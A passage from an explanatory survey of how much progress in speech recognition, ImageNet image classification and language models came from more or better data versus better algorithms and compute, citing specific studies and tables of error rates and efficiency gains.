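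"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" explains why speech recognition and translation succeeded before many easier tasks. People caption broadcasts and translate documents every day for their own reasons, so many examples of the whole task already exist. Nobody parses sentences as part of ordinary life, so a treebank needs paid annotators. This helps explain why parliamentary debates served IBM better than the Lancaster treebank did.

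Halevy and colleagues compare simple models trained on a lot of data with elaborate models trained on little. Their comparison leaves out elaborate models trained on a lot of data, which later produced the biggest improvements. Language models later developed much as they recommended, by learning from unlabelled text. But they also advised storing the details of the data in huge tables of word sequences and relying on existing words instead of inventing abstract concepts. Neural networks do nearly the opposite, since they compress the data into parameters and form their own internal representations.

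### The same recordings with a new model

In 2010 most speech recognisers still relied on hidden Markov models. They used a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell curves, to measure how well a sound fitted each of the model's states. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft then replaced this component with a deep neural network and kept the rest of the design.

Seide, Li and Yu (2011) report in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that a deep neural network reduced the word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, or by about a third. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The network and the earlier model were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, so the improvement did not come from additional recordings.

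An older type of system had reached almost the same score by using more speech. The table shows both results and the steps that led to the final network.

| Model | Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 29.4% |
| Same, with neighbouring moments of sound as input | 309 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 19.6% |
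| Same, with more accurate labels | 309 | 18.6% |
| Same, after removing small weights | 309 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, with extra processing | 2,000 | 18.6% |

Switching to the new model helped about as much as training the older system on 6.5 times as much speech (2,000 hours instead of 309). The true figure is probably higher, because the older system also adapted itself to each speaker and combined the results of several passes over the recording, while the network made one pass without adapting. On another set of phone calls, the network had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 17.1% for the older system.

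If the older system's error rate followed a power law, its fall from 27.4% to 18.6% over 2.7 doublings of training speech means that each doubling cut errors by about 13%. Some of that reduction came from the extra processing. If speech alone had cut errors by 10% per doubling, the older system would have needed about 13 times as much speech, or roughly 4,100 hours, to match the network.

Most of the gain came from depth. Going from one hidden layer to seven, with about the same number of parameters, cut the error rate by 6.1 points. The shallow network did worse than Gaussian mixtures until it also received neighbouring moments of sound as input, so switching to neural networks did not by itself improve accuracy.

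More accurate training labels accounted for one point of the nearly nine-point drop in the error rate. These labels identify which state each moment of sound belongs to, and researchers produce them by running an existing recogniser over the transcripts.

The improvement was largest on phone calls. On 50 hours of broadcast news, the error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, and on 1,400 hours of YouTube audio it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%. The benefit was larger for Google's voice-input system, where a network trained on 5,870 hours had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for an older model trained on far more speech.

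More text helped during the same period, but not as much. *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chelba, 2012) reports that larger language models, trained by Google on up to 230 billion words, cut word errors by 6% to 10%. In Microsoft's voice search, doubling the transcribed speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of sentences that the network got completely right by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points from switching from Gaussian mixtures to the network.

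This is the best evidence in the history of speech recognition against the data-centric view, but computing power was also partly responsible. Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models long before 2011, and slow training was one of the main obstacles in the 1990s. Graphics chips later made training between ten and a hundred times faster.

Data and algorithms soon advanced together again. By 2015 IBM had reached an error rate of 8.0% on the test where the 2011 network scored 16.1%. IBM's system used 2,000 hours of speech, new kinds of network and better language models, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

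### Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues reversed the 2011 experiment in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. They changed the data and kept a standard model, training a transformer on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They chose an existing architecture so that improvements to the model would not confuse the results.

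The clearest benefit was on unfamiliar recordings. On LibriSpeech, a common test that uses recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud, Whisper and an earlier model trained on LibriSpeech both had an error rate of 2.7%. On 13 other English tests, including meetings, phone calls and a harder set of audiobooks, Whisper made about half as many errors as the earlier model on average. The smallest Whisper model did worse on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained models on the other tests.

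The earlier model also used a different training method, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Still, breadth of data is the most likely reason the two models tied on audiobooks but differed so much on everything else. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) similarly takes Whisper as evidence that large, varied data can replace carefully curated datasets and complicated training objectives.

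Radford and colleagues also trained models of one size on different fractions of the data.

| Hours of audio | Error rate, English | Error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first doubling of the training data cut English errors by 36%, but the final 12.5-fold increase cut them by only 9%. The amount of extra data needed to match an improvement in the model therefore depends on how much data a system already has. For English in 2022, even a modest improvement to the model could reduce errors as much as an enormous amount of extra audio, while less common languages still had much to gain from more data. Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training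 data.

They were unsure why the improvement slowed. The model may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the audio, or English recognition may have been approaching the accuracy of human transcribers. If the model limited the improvement, the table understates how much the additional audio could help.

Many online transcripts came from other speech recognisers, and the researchers removed those they could detect so that Whisper would not learn their mistakes. According to *ConvexLLM* (2026), however, OpenAI later trained Whisper-large-v3 mostly on machine-made transcripts, using 4 million hours of audio with these and 1 million hours with ordinary web transcripts.

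Machine-made transcripts can be good training data if the system that produces them is good enough. *VSRo-200* (2026) tested this on lip reading in Romanian. Models trained on 100 hours of video had an error rate of 53.3% with human transcripts and 53.6% with machine-made ones. Adding another 100 hours of machine-transcribed video cut the rate to 48.8%. This result fits IBM's old preference for quantity over quality better than Banko and Brill's experiment does, although producing the transcripts required an existing, good recogniser.

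### Recognisers since 2025

Much recent work aims to extend recognisers to languages with little transcribed speech, where small amounts of data have large effects. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) tested a recogniser on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Its word error rate was 44.4% without extra training, 47.6% after training on one hour of speech, 12.5% after 50 hours and 7.7% after 1,000 hours.

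Training on a tiny amount of speech spread over many languages can also help. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) trained existing speech recognition models on 25 short clips in each of 50 languages, a total of about two hours. The average share of wrong characters fell from 54.6% to 32.3% for a recent Whisper model and from 65.7% to 38.4% for a smaller one. For the same amount of training, new clips generally helped more than repeating the old ones.

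These gains depend on the recognisers' earlier training on other speech, and they vary with the language and the model. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), increasing the Swahili training data from 50 to 400 hours cut one model's error rate from 26.4% to 11.4%. Increasing the Luganda data from 100 to 200 hours cut it only from 42.8% to 40.5%.

Developers are enlarging models as well as datasets. *OWLS* (2025) models the word error rate as a power law in model size, data or compute, so each doubling of one removes a similar share of the errors as long as the other two are plentiful. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 4.3 million hours of audio in more than 1,600 languages, and argues that model size matters at least as much as the design of the training objective.

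*Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) allows a rough comparison of data with model size. In one experiment, raising the training speech from 100 to 960 hours cut errors on clean audiobook recordings from 11.3% to 4.6%. Making the model nearly three times as wide then cut them to 3.4%. Adding data reduced errors more, but the increase in data was also larger.

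*From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL* (2026) comes closer to the kind of comparison Seide and colleagues made, but with the model fixed. It used the same transformer design as an earlier Finnish project and increased the untranscribed audio for pre-training from 158,000 to 471,000 hours. Errors on difficult broadcast speech fell by 9.5% to 12.8%, or roughly 6% to 8% per doubling of the audio. The new audio also came from more varied programmes, so some of the gain may be due to that variety.

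The same project compared the transformer with two designs that add convolution. Convolution helped most in small models, and the gap narrowed as models approached a billion parameters. All three designs use attention, so their similar results provide little evidence about older model types, such as Gaussian mixtures.

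## Image recognition on a fixed dataset

Image recognition comes close to a natural experiment on data and algorithms. From 2010, research teams competed every year to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The training set stayed about the same size for the competition's first six years, and its images stopped changing in 2012, while the methods changed almost completely.

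### Building ImageNet

ImageNet's creators wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of synonyms from general to specific, and entered the names into several image search engines. Each query returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they added variants such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

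Search results are often wrong, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Workers read the definition of an object and marked which pictures in a set contained it. Several people voted on each picture, with more votes for difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" than for easier ones such as "cat". An independent check found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

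By 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million images in almost 22,000 categories. The ImageNet competition used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, an older competition, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

Simple yes-or-no questions made it affordable to label millions of pictures, but each label carries little information. Picking one category out of 1,000 conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so all the labels in the training set amount to at most about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. An expert explaining how to identify a Burmese cat would describe its coat and the shape of its head. The label includes neither these features nor the cat's position in the picture, so the learning algorithm has to discover them from the pixels.

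Each picture also has only one label, even if it shows several objects. The competition allowed for this by accepting five guesses per picture. Its main measure, the top-5 error, is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

### Six years of winners

The table gives the winning entries. The results for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and are for entries that used only the competition's own training images. The 2015 result comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

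| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Training images | Changes in data and use of outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 1,261,406 | First year |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 1,229,413 | 321 categories changed |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1,281,167 | 90 categories replaced with dog breeds; AlexNet reached 15.3% with outside data |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 1,281,167 | Same images; Clarifai reached 11.2% with outside data |
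| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 1,281,167 | Same images; new separate track for outside data, best result 11.4% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 1,281,167 | Same images |

Between 2012 and 2015, the error rate fell by a factor of 4.6 with no new training images. For comparison, a person who had practised on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1% on a sample of the test images, and another who had practised on 100 had one of 12.0%.

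Comparing only the 2012 results is fairer, because every team had the same images that year. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, so AlexNet's method lowered the error rate by almost ten percentage points. Extra ImageNet pictures lowered AlexNet's error rate by only 1.1 points.

### What was new in AlexNet

For earlier winning systems, people designed features that summarised, for example, the directions of edges in each part of a picture, and a fairly simple classifier learned from those summaries. AlexNet learned directly from pixel colours.

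Much of AlexNet's design was decades old. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a forerunner of the convolutional network by 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. They used backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each parameter should change. AlexNet was also a convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

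LeCun's network had about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), had 60 million. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable parameters, and removing any of the middle ones made it about two percentage points less accurate. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. AlexNet also used a simpler rule to compute each unit's output, which sped up training.

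The network had 60 million parameters and the labels contained only 13 million bits, so it could easily have memorised the training set. To prevent this, Krizhevsky and colleagues used regularisation, a set of methods that discourage memorising. They trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the pictures. They also used dropout, a new method that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

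### Why 2012 and not 1995?

In 2012 every team had the same images, and the training sets of the two previous years had been about as large. AlexNet's lead must therefore have come from the network, the graphics processors or both, which is evidence against Morris's account of the breakthrough. The results don't show how much was due to the algorithm and how much to computing power, because a network this large would have been impractical to train without the graphics processors.

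Supporters of the data-centric view can reply that convolutional networks had existed for more than 20 years but achieved little outside narrow tasks such as reading handwriting. Caltech 101, a standard image collection from 2004, usually provided 15 to 30 training pictures per category, compared with at least 732 in the 2012 competition. A network like AlexNet would probably have memorised such a small set. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the large amount of training data, along with efficient code and graphics processors, made it possible to learn directly from images.

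Having many pictures was not enough by itself. TinyImages had 80 million small pictures in 2008, but nobody had checked the labels, and many were wrong. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the ImageNet competition as a catalyst and test bed for the new networks, and says it did not produce them.

The lack of a large, clean dataset therefore helps explain why the breakthrough didn't come in 1995, although computers were also far too slow then. It doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 instead of 2010, or why errors kept falling so quickly on the same images afterwards.

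Later algorithms also help on small datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) report in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Andrej Karpathy more than halved the error of LeCun's 1989 network by adding modern techniques, including dropout, without using more data or compute. But a small transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network performed badly, so some modern designs are better only at larger scales.

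### When the data changed too

The competition's object detection task, in which teams had to find every instance of 200 kinds of object, was less controlled. The winning score rose from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the organisers had greatly enlarged the training set between the two years, and the 2014 winner also used the images from the classification task.

A team from the University of Amsterdam tested its methods on different training sets, so readers can follow the gain step by step.

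| Method | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 detection images | 22.6 |
| 2013 | 2014 detection images | 26.3 |
| 2014 | 2014 detection images | 32.0 |
| 2014 | 2014 detection images and classification images | 35.4 |

Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the rise in the winning score to "impressive algorithmic innovation and not just" more training data. This is fair for the winner, GoogLeNet, which scored 8.5 points more than the Amsterdam team's best entry using the same two sources of data. But data accounted for slightly more than half of the Amsterdam team's own gain, adding 7.1 points, while the new method added 5.7.

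### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu made the best-known attempt to divide the credit for progress on ImageNet. They collected results for 124 models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its year, its training compute and its number of training images:

accuracy ≈ S(a + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × log compute) × S(b + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × log images).

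S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants. The first factor measures how much compute limits the model, and the second measures how much data limits it. Algorithmic progress is the improvement over the years when compute and the number of images stay the same.

A year of progress adds 0.159 to the first factor, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. Better algorithms therefore had the same effect as doubling compute about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, averaged over many resamplings of the models, is nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

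The small coefficient of 0.019 means that algorithms reduced the need for data much less than the need for compute, and the effect on data is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Compute-saving algorithms explained an estimated 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-saving algorithms.

They divided the credit for an improvement using the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could have changed. Suppose an old method with little compute classifies 60% of pictures correctly. A new method alone raises this to 66%, more compute alone raises it to 70%, and both together raise it to 80%. The new method adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its average is 8. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its average is 12. The method therefore gets 40% of the credit and compute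 gets 60%. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

Some of their results are:

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | No change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large transformer | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Epoch AI summarises the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

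Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated earlier, in 2020, that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. The halving time depends heavily on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, but less than one month for 88%. Old methods can reach an easy target with more compute, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

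The 10% for data is not a fair measure of how much better datasets can help. More than half of the models trained on exactly the same images, so data could not contribute to the differences between them. For the others, the formula includes the number of images but not their quality, so any improvement from cleaner labels goes into the yearly term and counts as algorithmic progress. The study is still good evidence that algorithms and compute can produce large gains on a fixed dataset.

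### Three hundred million pictures

By 2017 some networks had over 100 layers, but researchers still usually trained them on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million pictures. An algorithm had labelled the pictures using information from the web, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

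They trained a standard 101-layer ResNet on this collection and then on ImageNet. Its top prediction was correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone, a small gain from about 250 times as many pictures. The benefit was larger in object detection, where the score on PASCAL VOC rose from 76.3 to 81.4.

Each tenfold increase in the number of pictures raised detection scores by roughly the same amount. Larger networks gained more from the extra pictures, which on another detection test added 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.87 for a 50-layer one. More categories made little difference. A network trained on 30 million pictures with 18,000 categories scored 31.9, compared with 31.2 for one trained on the same number of pictures with about 1,000 categories.

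Training on the larger collection also took about eight times as many steps, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra compute. But Sun and colleagues stopped after four of the ten planned passes through the data, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. They think their results understate the value of the data.

Later collections replaced category labels with captions from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures, and the public LAION-5B collection has 5.85 billion. A caption can contain far more information than a category label, though many web captions don't match their pictures.

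Using captions well also required a better training objective. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) say in *DINOv3* that training on captions and similar information reached its full potential only when models such as CLIP learned to match each picture with its own caption. Earlier systems tried to predict the caption's words.

### Better pictures for the same model

Siméoni and colleagues, mostly at Meta, also tested the effect of choosing better pictures. Their model, DINOv3, learns from images without labels or captions. They selected training images from a pool of about 17 billion from Instagram in two ways. Clustering groups similar pictures and samples the groups evenly, so that common subjects don't dominate. Retrieval selects pictures similar to those in existing research datasets. They trained a model on each set for the same number of steps.

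| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Identifying species (iNaturalist) | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The final mixture cut errors in identifying species by more than half, but raised ImageNet accuracy by only 2.4 points. Measuring progress only on ImageNet would miss most of this benefit.

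*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) argues that this kind of selection is too closely tailored to benchmarks and could make a model fragile in unfamiliar situations. The final mixture even includes ImageNet. But the clustering method doesn't search for pictures that resemble the benchmarks, and it still produced large gains in identifying species and landmarks, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on that tailoring.

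DataComp, a benchmark for selecting captioned images, reverses the design of the ImageNet competition. It fixes the training code and compute, and competitors choose only the data, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that this kind of filtering typically keeps 10% to 30% of the original data and produces better models than training on the full set.

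*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to a model that answers questions about pictures. An AI agent chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, and the resulting model scored 34.3. Models trained on 200,000 random examples averaged 34.0, so good selection helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in data. This probably overstates the benefit, because the agent made ten attempts and used the test scores to improve its choices. A model trained on the whole pool scored 37.1, so selection did not fully make up for using less data.

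Algorithms still matter when the data is carefully chosen. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used 161 million pictures, about a tenth as many as DINOv3, and attributes its gains to a new training objective rather than an advantage in data. Most of those pictures had been selected from a pool of two billion, so the result is evidence against needing a larger dataset, but it doesn't show that selection is unimportant.

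DINOv3 also needed a new objective to benefit from long training. As training continued, the model got better at classifying whole pictures but worse at marking the exact outlines of objects. After about 200,000 steps, the similarities it computed between parts of a picture became less reliable. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this by training the model to keep those similarities close to the ones computed by an earlier version of itself. It got better at marking outlines within 10,000 steps.

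## Experiments that vary data and algorithms separately in language models

Language-model researchers once competed on small datasets with fixed training text, such as the Penn Treebank, much as the ImageNet teams did with photographs. Developers of later, larger models changed the training text about as often as their methods, so a list of those models can't show which change helped. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of data and methods with statistics, and more recently by training old and new designs side by side.

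### Half the compute every eight months

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They adapted the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used on ImageNet results and applied it to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took each model's loss on a standard collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and fitted a formula:

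loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β.

A, B, α and β are constants. Effective parameters are the model's real parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady rate over time, and effective tokens are the real tokens multiplied by a similar but separate factor. If the parameter factor doubled every 24 months and the token factor every 12, effective compute would double every eight months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8), because it depends on the product of parameters and tokens.

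Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, better methods would have been worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while compute itself grew about a millionfold. They warn that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

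The token factor rises if algorithms learn more from each word or if the text itself gets better, and Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the two. This is a serious gap, because most of the efficiency gain they found was in the use of tokens. More efficient use of tokens accounts for 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and more efficient use of parameters for only 2.1%. Larger models and datasets account for the rest. Better text would produce this pattern. Anson Ho, a joint first author, has since written for Epoch AI that the pattern is weak evidence for data, because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it.

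The formula also ties progress to the date, but newer models were usually bigger too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes supposes that developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years. If the transformer's advantage over its predecessor is ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the formula shows a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years, or nearly 40% a year.

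### Old parts in a new model

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so better data could not contribute to any gain they measured. In one set of experiments, called ablations, they replaced one part of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

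| Modern part | Older part | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| An optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

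Even these modest gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old parts at once, the modern version's advantage was 1.33-fold, while the gains measured separately multiplied to 3.55-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. With the switch to the transformer from an older design included, the combined gain is 7.9-fold, against a predicted 21.7-fold.

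A factor of almost 3,000 is still unexplained. Either Ho and colleagues' figure was far too high, or some of the gains are much larger in big models than in small ones.

### A lead that grows with compute

The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the first version of their paper, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. In a later revision, the first figure is 7.9.

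The revised results follow curves of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is compute and 1.9 is roughly the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, and the gap widens with every further tenfold increase.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which they take as the compute frontier in 2025. In the first version, the total gain since the LSTM was 21,400-fold. Replacing the LSTM contributed a factor of 846, a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and text contributed a factor of nearly 10, and everything else combined contributed a factor of less than 3. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 91% of the gain.

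This extrapolates the curve far beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM in the revised experiments had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs. An LSTM would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the transformer at 3 × 10¹⁶, so even the 26-fold figure relies on the fitted curve. Frontier compute is about two million times that of the largest LSTM.

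The total is therefore fragile. For 2023, the first version gave 6,930 and the revision gives 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the revised total could range from 485 to 35,860, and a stricter version of the same check gives 17 to 2.16 million. The growing lead is much better supported than any particular total.

If most of the gain does depend on scale, then it required more compute as well as better algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to calculate the gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. It would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of it would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

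The choice of baseline can even determine whether there has been any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Compared with an LSTM, the design's advantage grows by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays at a constant factor of two, so the yearly progress is zero. The models are the same in both cases. (The constant factor comes from mixture-of-experts, and may be wrong. Forethought cites two other studies in which that gain also grows with compute, one estimating it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰.)

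### Where data hides in the algorithmic total

The rule worth nearly a factor of 10 concerns how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. At 10²³ FLOPs, the older rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

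Gundlach and colleagues count this as an algorithmic improvement, since someone had to discover it. But developers applied the discovery by training smaller models on far more text. A supporter of the data-centric view could fairly credit the data with part of the gain, because the discovery would have been useless without the extra 500 billion tokens.

The total leaves out data quality because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They cite a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, although the same comparison reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Their total fell short of the 22,000 by a factor of about 3.2 in the first version, and by about 6.5 after revision. This gap isn't an upper limit on what data could have contributed, because an experiment with a single dataset can't show how much other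 datasets would have helped. One of the co-authors has also rejected reading the gap as a limit.

### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

In 2026, researchers ran the experiment that Millidge had proposed, on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one publicly documented training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-based collection behind GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

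Every run used the same method of splitting text into tokens. For each combination, the researchers tried several model sizes to find the best use of the compute. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and looked for the least compute each newer combination needed to match the 2019 baseline.

At the largest scale, the 2025 text increased compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the 2025 recipe increased it 3.7-fold. With the new text, the old recipe needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the result it had reached with the old text at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

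The 12-fold gain probably came from better text rather than more text. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion. It was therefore large enough for these models, so the much larger datasets that followed could help only if their text was more useful.

Although The Pile is newer than OpenWebText, it did much worse. The researchers think this is because its main strength was the variety of its sources, but their tests consist of questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law. They also say the multipliers are quite sensitive to which recipe or collection represents each year.

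### Twelve times 3.7 is 44

The researchers concluded that the gains from training text and training recipe are mostly independent. If so, a model with both improvements should be about 44 times as efficient as the baseline. But they also report that the two together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

| | 2019 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
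| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | About 15 |

Measurement noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The researchers' error bars for the joint gain run from a factor of 1.49 to 1.65 a year, or 11 to 20 over six years. Multiplying the lowest values within the separate error bars for text and recipe still gives 26.

Their argument for independence rests instead on the test scores of all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in those scores. But an additive model can explain most of the variation even when the gains overlap heavily. Fitted to the four numbers in the table, counted in doublings, such a model explains about 94% of their variation, even though the combined gain is only a third of what independence predicts. Each combination also had just one run, so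 some of the 12% left unexplained in the 49 scores is noise.

Additive scores would translate into multiplying gains only if every combination's score rose by the same fixed amount with each doubling of compute. Small models often score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, so this condition may well fail at the low end. Better recipes and cleaner text may also partly solve the same problem. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

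The overlap lowers the recipe's share of the gain. With the 2025 text already in place, switching to the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25, whereas with the 2025 recipe in place, the new text still adds a factor of about 4. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives text 2.8 of the 3.9 doublings, or 72%, compared with 66% if the gains had been independent. Data still accounts for most of the gain, but multiplying the two headline figures would overstate the combined gain.

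### What might change in larger models

The models in the crossed experiment were tiny compared with current ones. Forethought puts today's training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten million times the experiment's largest run. The researchers note that several inventions in their recipes are meant to keep large models stable or to handle long texts, so they had little chance to help in this experiment.

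The gain from better text could also shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and applied five common filters to it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as training seemed to help, and measured the models' loss on three other collections of text.

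For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to match training on four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five after enough training. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

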